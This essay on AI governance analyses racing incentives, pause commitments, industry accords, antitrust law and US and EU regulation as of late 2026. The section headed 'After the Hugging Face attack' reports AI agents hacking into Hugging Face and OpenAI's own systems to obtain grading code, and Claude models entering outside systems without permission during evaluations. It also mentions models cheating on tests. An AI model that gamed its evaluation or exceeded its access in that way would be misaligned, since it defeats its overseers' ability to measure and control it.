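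Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a $15 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, making it worth $75 billion to society. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose only a tenth of that amount, so the safeguard is worth $7.5 billion to the company. If the safeguard costs $20 billion, a company that cares only about profit will not buy it. After a disaster that killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Zuckerberg's argument that liability gives companies enough reason to be careful is therefore strongest for small and medium-sized harms.

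Insurers could fill part of the gap by charging careless companies more. But Anthropic warned in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance can discourage failures that happen often enough for insurers to estimate their cost.

Besides avoiding unreliable agents, business customers can write safety terms into their contracts. Sharma suggests negotiating the right to be told when a developer weakens a promised protection, and to end the contract if that happens. These terms mainly protect the customer's own business.

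Reputation seems to matter less in AI than in some other industries. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people do not tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures". An airline crash is easy to recognise and blame on somebody, whereas a user often cannot tell that a model has cheated.

Companies also compete for researchers, many of whom care about safety, so a company with a bad safety record might struggle to hire them. Coxon's resignation, only days before Amodei's call for a slowdown, helped make the subject a matter of public debate. But resignations can also leave a company with staff who worry less about safety, and very high pay makes it easier to hire despite a bad record. Karpf mentions advertised salaries of around $400,000 for entry-level jobs at Anthropic.

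All these forces apply only to harm that the company itself would suffer. Disclosure rules for listed companies have the same limitation. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that Anthropic wrote little about risks to everyone else and argued that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

### A race to the bottom or to the top

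In a race to the bottom, each company lowers its standards because its rivals have lowered theirs. Anthropic's founders hoped to start a "race to the top" instead, in which a safety-minded company does well and others copy its practices. Amodei still argues that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety.

Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that Anthropic can raise its rivals' safety standards only if it stays at the frontier of the technology it calls dangerous. Staying there takes revenue, investment and ever more capable models. Rivals may copy its safeguards, but they also have to develop models as quickly as it does.

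*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* connects this pressure to Anthropic's safety policy, which the company loosened as its valuation rose. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, the same month a funding round valued it at $380 billion. The timing suggests a link, but valuations rose almost continuously in this period, so nearly any policy change would have coincided with a funding round.

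On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Their description of Anthropic's strategy matches Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. Whether that strategy makes the company unsafe depends partly on what it is compared with. Anthropic's newest models cheat far less than most in Gray Swan's tests, but a company can be safer than its competitors and still take more risk than any company should.

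Developers have improved safeguards that customers notice or that cost little, but they have been much less willing to accept long delays. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is prepared to host outside evaluators even if other companies do not, but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does. The phrase "race to the bottom" fairly describes how competition affects the speed of development, but not how it affects the reliability of products.

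### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Companies can also spend money to change the rules. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Although these figures from early in the 2026 US election campaign are large for politics, they are small for the industry. Anthropic's donation equals less than 0.02% of what it raised in November. The money went to opposing sides, so AI companies and their investors disagree about regulation.

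Critics of Anthropic's side say it wants regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, an investor and formerly Trump's AI adviser, argues that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and freely available models. He calls an agency that approves models a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and says it would create long queues and put the United States behind China.

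Karpf agrees that Anthropic's proposals favour Anthropic, pointing out that the company wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. But he reaches the opposite conclusion to Sacks and wants tougher regulation that the industry does not design. He thinks inspectors paid by AI companies would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed, and that only government enforcement can keep them independent.

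Amodei replied to the accusation in an August 2026 post, which Kahn summarises. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn concedes that large companies usually find it easier to comply with regulation. But he notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content.

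The exemptions address concerns about start-ups well. They do less for a company like xAI, which trails the leaders but is big enough to fall under the rules. Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on which companies it binds. If only the top companies slow down, others catch up, as the analyst Dan Ives predicted in September for Meta and for software companies, but if everyone slows down equally, the leaders keep their lead. An agreement that slows everyone equally would reduce risk more, but it is also the kind that Anthropic's critics have most reason to suspect.

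A slowdown can benefit the company that proposes it and still make the public safer, so proof of a selfish motive would not show that the slowdown is a bad idea. It would be a reason to let someone other than the leading companies write the details.

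## Whether AI companies can bind one another by promises

A developer that would lose money by slowing down alone can try to get its rivals to slow down with it. Where no law requires restraint, it has to rely on promises. A unilateral promise applies whatever other companies do, while a conditional promise takes effect only if rivals act too. In a joint commitment, several companies accept the same duties and let outsiders check that they comply.

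Rivals can believe a company's unilateral promise if outsiders would notice a breach and breaking the promise would hurt the company more than keeping it. A conditional promise also needs a precise condition and a way to check whether rivals have met it. A joint commitment needs inspectors who share their findings with the other companies, and a penalty that outweighs the gain from racing.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

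In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

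The February 2026 version dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The company retained a weaker promise to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks from its models and released one in August 2026.

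The promise to publish reports is easier to believe than the promise to pause was, because publishing a report is a small burden and anyone can see whether it has appeared. A pause would have set Anthropic back most when the race was closest, and the company could rewrite its policy before that point. A rival that relied on the 2023 promise could not have enforced it.

### How much one company can achieve alone

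In a June 2026 essay about AI that can build its own successors, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the public deliberation that is missing. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, quotes Anthropic's view of a lone pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) and agrees that it would accomplish little.

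Gan calculated what happens in the model of three racing developers if one commits to less capability research and the other two adjust. The last column below follows from Gan's payoff formula.

| Lone developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three did the same | Change in the lone developer's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% | None |
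| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | About −1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | About −3% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | About −21% |

If one developer nearly halts its research while the others continue, it achieves about 27% of the reduction in risk that a rule binding all of them would bring. No company run for profit would choose this, because its chance of winning the commercial prize would drop from a third to about 1%, while each rival's expected value would more than double.

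Milder restraint looks much better in the model. A developer that cuts its research share from 50% to 10% loses almost nothing, because a seven-point drop in the risk of catastrophe nearly makes up for its worse odds of winning the prize. The model therefore supports Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, but not an argument against slowing down somewhat. However, it leaves out foreign rivals and the customers a company would lose in the meantime.

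### Clauses that let standards slip

Other companies also wrote exceptions into their safety policies in case a rival was careless. In the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

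Google DeepMind set a looser condition in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), saying that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols. It also described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), rivals' models could also affect Meta's commitments, because Meta judged a model by whether it would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. A model does not do that if a rival's model already offers the same help.

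Anthropic's current policy also leaves room for this kind of argument, subject to the approval of its board and trust.

Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own, because a company that keeps an expensive safeguard does little to protect the public if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if every company has one, a single careless release can loosen standards across the industry, and each company decides for itself whether its rival has been careless. OpenAI's version limits the damage best, since its standards can fall only to a level above the rival's.

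In theory, the same clauses could deter carelessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can restrain each other by threatening to race if the other does. This works when each firm expects the other to carry out the threat and fears the result. The companies' clauses are poor threats because they permit a company to relax its standards but do not require it to, and a rival that thinks the risk is low would not mind if the company relaxed them.

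### Promises to slow down if others do

OpenAI's charter contains one of the industry's oldest conditional promises, which is to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026) objects in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter has no measurable criteria for which projects qualify or when they are close. By Amodei's forecast at Davos, Anthropic might already have met the two-year condition in January 2026, but the two companies kept competing.

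Anthropic made a broader offer in its June essay. If developers could check on one another, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The word "expect" makes this closer to a forecast than a promise. Anthropic did say that a credible pause would need terms for what triggers it, what ends it, and who decides disputes, and would have to include well-resourced developers in several countries.

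If two companies each promise to slow down once the other has, both can keep their promises without either ever slowing down, and nobody can tell from their behaviour whether they meant it. If a company instead promises to slow down regardless of what others do, others can see when it breaks that promise. To avoid waiting on each other indefinitely, companies need a common starting date or an outside body that tells them all to begin, along with some way to see that the others have begun.

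In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. According to Felstead, this was because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their evaluation was being scored. The break-in gave companies a common reason to reconsider. On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and took private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI's two-week pause in parts of its training, the clearest slowdown by a leading developer that year, did not depend on any promise from a rival.

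Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have had this problem. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during evaluations, and Meta has also disclosed an incident. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

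That same month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down, but they wanted a slowdown to be an option and thought the world lacked the means to carry one out.

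The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, but they could not commit their employers. Two months after Zhao signed, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, and that companies should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Such knowledge is useful in an assurance game. With the payoffs used earlier, a developer holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and the signatures of the rival's senior scientists are some evidence of what the rival will do.

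In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees, so the evaluators could check training as well as finished models and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing would mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

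He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Now he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones in July, but more capable, could take over the internet. An extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

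The leaders of the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But Amodei had committed Anthropic only to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk also backed the call to slow down (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). He proposed that competitors test one another's models, and Hassabis proposed a standards body, but neither man committed his company to a slower schedule.

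By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, Amodei wrote in his second essay. He also outlined a law with five elements:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- outsiders would test and audit them;
- embedded evaluators would become compulsory;
- a speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development;
- the government would pace the frontier as a whole.

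Anthropic has taken what Dario Amodei calls first steps towards voluntarily following the principles of the proposed law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's further conditions that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that a company that complies with the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

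Amodei also described how a unilateral promise can spread without any agreement. When researchers choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead the other companies. The approach seems suited to practices that would set a rival back little compared with losing good researchers, and not to a long delay, which would set it back far more.

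### A limit that companies could measure

Companies cannot agree to stop at a certain level of capability unless they can measure capability. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise the limits over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure.

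Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *n* words of a passage probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, predicting each from the words before it, its perplexity is 1/(*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

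Perplexity would be a convenient basis for a limit in an agreement because it is a single number that companies can calculate without building a new test for every skill. It also falls fairly smoothly as developers train larger models on more text, so they would know when they were approaching the limit.

Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he raised three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it a much better agent without making it better at predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep improving its models that way. It could also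 game the measure by training a model to do slightly worse on the test passages.

The objections are serious, and to some degree they apply to any single measure. Several tests combined, or a limit on computing power, would be harder to get around but also harder to agree on. So far the companies have exchanged ideas and Anthropic has published data, but no company has accepted a limit.

### The White House accord

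The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Mascellino lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected a slowdown that month, but they could sign because the accord does not require one.

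Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
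4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

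In December the companies agreed on dates. Each should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each should also have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The target for board committees is softer, since the companies only "will aim" to have them meet by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date has been fixed for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the audit is never finished.

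Gan argues that the accord can lower risk by making companies put more effort into safety, but does not reduce their incentive to speed up. Each developer can still choose how much capability research to do, and gains as much as before from arriving early. Even if the audits led to the fivefold rise in safety spending considered earlier, developers would still race, and the risk in the main example would stay above 50%. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would let each company keep setting its own pace.

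A voluntary pledge on speed would not hold in the model either. A developer that broke the pledge would gain nearly as much from each month it saved as a racing developer loses by delaying a month alone, and the pledge has no penalty to cancel that gain.

Gan's model does not measure how well audits work. Audits could slow a company down indirectly, because a board committee that learns of a serious failure is supposed to make sure someone fixes it, and that could delay a release. The larger weakness is that the auditors report to the company they audit, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the results. Rivals therefore learn little about whether a competitor is holding back, which they would need to know in an assurance game.

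### What antitrust law forbids

A stronger agreement could be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification.

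The first legal test for a pause is whether an agreement exists. Section 1 does not apply when a company decides on its own to stop training, but Anthropic and Felstead think this kind of pause achieves little.

If the companies do have an agreement, a court would ask whether it limits output. Felstead uses a scheme from *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) to show how much the answer depends on the agreement's design. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They investigate the danger and resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds. If the companies sign a formal agreement to do this, they promise one another not to develop or release products, which a court could find illegal per se. The scheme is easier to defend if each company signs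 a separate contract with a common auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978 an engineering association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards pauses that prevent catastrophes, because most of the potential victims do no business with the companies.

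Even if a friendly administration declined to prosecute, state attorneys general and private parties could still sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

### Safe harbours and whether companies need them

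Existing law protects some cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to actual losses. Joint safety testing could qualify, but the act doesn't cover agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law, and Felstead suggests either extending it to the risks of frontier models or passing a similar law.

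The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented, later became the FTC's chair and is now a vice chair of the White House task force that oversees the accord. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. Felstead would prefer a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, but he does not expect one soon.

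Companies have cooperated where the legal risk is low. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details of the agreement are public. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year, but only models they had already released. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may explain this limit, though a wish to protect trade secrets could also explain it.

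Amodei wants the US government to waive antitrust law for some kinds of coordination, and Constantin adds that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that safety talks can go ahead in the meantime. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because a narrow one would be harder to use as cover for ordinary collusion.

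Altman thinks the companies need no exemption to begin. That is true of embedded evaluators, published risk reports and joint testing, which each company can adopt without promising a rival that it will hold anything back. It is much less clear for the capability limits that he and Brockman proposed in November, because agreeing on those limits would mean agreeing on when companies may release better products.

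## Overlapping and competing regulators

A law could impose limits that AI companies cannot safely agree on among themselves. But several governments and agencies have power over the same few companies, and no single regulator can set rules for the whole industry. Each regulator may respond sensibly to the others and still end up with a result it dislikes.

### How several regulators can do worse than one

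In regulatory competition, governments lower their standards to attract or keep business. Suppose a strict safety rule is worth 3 to each of two states, and a state that is strict alone loses business worth 4 to its neighbour. If both are strict, each gets 3, and if both are lax, each gets 0. If only one is strict, it gets −1 and the lax state gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both end up lax. If being strict alone lost a state only 2, both would stay strict. Standards therefore fall when companies can easily move to escape a rule and their business is worth more than the rule.

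The opposite can happen when a rule covers everyone who sells in a territory, wherever they are based. A company cannot avoid such a rule by moving, so it must comply or give up the market. If making a separate version for that market costs more than complying everywhere, the strict rule becomes the general standard. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's car emission rules, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a European version, the Brussels effect. In Bradford's account, the effect requires a large market, a regulator able and willing to make and enforce strict rules, customers who cannot move, and a product that is hard to split into versions.

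Rules on training fit the last condition well, because no company would train a second frontier model for one state. A rule about what a chatbot must tell its users is easier to confine to one place. A small country has less influence in either case, since a company can stop selling there.

Several regulators can also leave a danger unaddressed because each hopes that another will act. Suppose that stopping the danger is worth 10 to every regulator, and that doing the work is a burden of 6 to whichever one acts. A single regulator would act. With two, suppose each holds off with probability *q*. Acting is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and waiting is worth 10(1 − *q*), so the two are equally attractive when *q* is 0.6, which leaves a 36% chance that neither acts. With five regulators, the same reasoning gives a 53% chance that none acts. Assigning the job to one of them in advance avoids this problem.

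If no regulator relies on the others, they may duplicate one another's work. This takes up companies' time, but it can also catch mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each find 70% of problems will together find 91%.

### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled on the other two.

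All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft, and decide whether to use or release them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report on its risks and intended uses.

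Developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California (24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury) and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026).

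These duties easily have effects beyond the states that impose them. Anyone can read a framework that a company publishes for California. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in an emergency, meets all three deadlines. The states also show little sign of undercutting one another, since Illinois added a duty to those it copied.

Weak compliance is a bigger problem. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that xAI satisfies California's law with a minimal framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. Bullock also expects Illinois's audits to weaken as auditors compete to cause AI companies the least trouble.

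### Attempts to override state law

Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law.

| Date | Attempt | State rules it targeted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Most rules that restrict AI | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
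| December 2025 | Executive order | Rules the administration considers "onerous" | States kept passing laws |
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Rules "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | The sponsors revised it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Not passed by early December 2026 |

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the December order relied on lawsuits and pressure. It required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws for a Justice Department task force by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Commerce Department missed that deadline. It had still not published a list after the Justice Department joined the Colorado case on 24 April, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's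 *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

That case concerns discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risk. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so a win for the department would not have established that states lack the power to regulate frontier models. Colorado has since replaced the law with one that is easier on business. The lawsuit and the state's wish to keep companies may both have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't show how much either mattered.

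The Great American AI Act came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Bullock thought its preemption went much too far. Courts would probably apply it to any state law that companies could obey only by changing how they train models, including some laws that protect children.

The two sponsors then narrowed it. The FRONTIER Act would block additional state duties only on subjects the federal law covers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for minors. State attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal law. Trahan's office says the consumer group Public Knowledge now supports the bill. In July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the bill's preemption clause and lack of whistleblower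 protection.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Some Democrats want tougher rules, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would also have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. The three state laws remain in place for now.

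Only part of this deadlock is a coordination failure. Many supporters of state laws would accept a strong federal law that replaced only the matching state rules, and so might many people who want a single standard. Neither group can pass such a law alone. But people who want few rules at any level have interests that conflict with those of both groups.

### Improvised federal rules

While trying to limit state regulation, the administration began to restrict models itself. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its new model, Claude Fable 5. Bullock explains that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The administration acted because of a security vulnerability, but people disagreed about how serious it was.

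A second intervention that summer concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes both interventions as improvised and reports that officials privately admitted they could not leave the industry entirely alone. An executive order in June had also set up voluntary pre-release testing led by the National Security Agency.

Within two months, the Justice Department attacked a state for restricting AI companies and the administration took a leading Anthropic model off the market. The same government did both, so a single national authority does not guarantee consistent policy. The federal government can also act quickly when it wants to, but the export powers it used to remove the model were not designed for that purpose, and Anthropic had no established procedure for contesting the decision.

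The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, use or release of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and appeal to a court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds, so the act would stop agencies from competing to do so.

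### One federal rule or many state rules

Supporters of federal preemption often complain that AI laws vary from state to state. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Erin Houchin's warning that the United States could fall behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

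The complaint is weak so far for frontier safety laws. Three states have them, and Bullock calls their transparency requirements substantially identical. The complaint would be stronger if states adopted conflicting rules on how companies train models, since a company could not obey both with one training run.

Bullock has a better argument for a federal rule. AI may need serious regulation within ten years, possibly within two, and only the federal government has the staff, authority and access to secret information to provide it. The government needs years to build expertise, so it should start now. A federal agency could also fix the weaknesses of the state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for company frameworks, which could rule out one as thin as xAI's. The under secretary would also license the organisations that assess the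 largest developers, and could write rules to keep those assessors independent.

The best argument for letting states experiment is that they have acted and Congress has not. States have also supplied material for federal law, since parts of the Great American AI Act copied California's text almost word for word. If Congress freezes the rules as they stood in 2026, states cannot respond to dangers that appear in 2027 or 2028, and Congress may take years to agree on an update. Relying on a single regulator also means that no other can step in if it fails. Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns.

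The need for federal expertise does not by itself justify preemption, because Congress could create a capable regulator, set minimum duties and let states add to them. Preemption is mainly a political concession, since Obernolte accepted stronger federal duties in exchange for limits on the states. The narrower preemption in the FRONTIER Act looks like a reasonable concession only if the new regulator does its job.

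### Why Europe delayed

The European Union postponed a central part of its AI Act in 2026, although having one law for 27 countries should make it less prone to a patchwork of rules. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

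When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards were not ready and that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver by April 2025. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows the standards, so without them companies would have had to guess what compliance meant.

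The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, also pressed for a delay, asking in July 2025 for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause that week, but four months later the Commission proposed one.

Coordination failure explains little of this. Any member state could have named its authority without waiting for the other 26, so the delay in naming them came from a lack of staff or political interest. The standards are missing mostly because of limited capacity, though experts from many countries and companies also had to agree on them, which takes longer than drafting rules in one office.

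The proposal also reflected a change of aim. It would have relieved companies of a duty to make sure their staff understand AI, which they could have met without any new standard. The Commission presented the package as a way to make Europe more competitive. If the Commission feared losing investment to countries with looser rules, the package was partly a response to regulatory competition, but some delay would probably have been necessary anyway.

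The postponement is weak evidence about frontier developers, because it delayed the rules for high-risk systems and did not suspend the AI Act's separate duties for companies that build general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025.

### Waiting for others

A British parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that countries should agree on principles first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham plans to pursue this agreement through a proposed Manchester Compact during Britain's G20 presidency.

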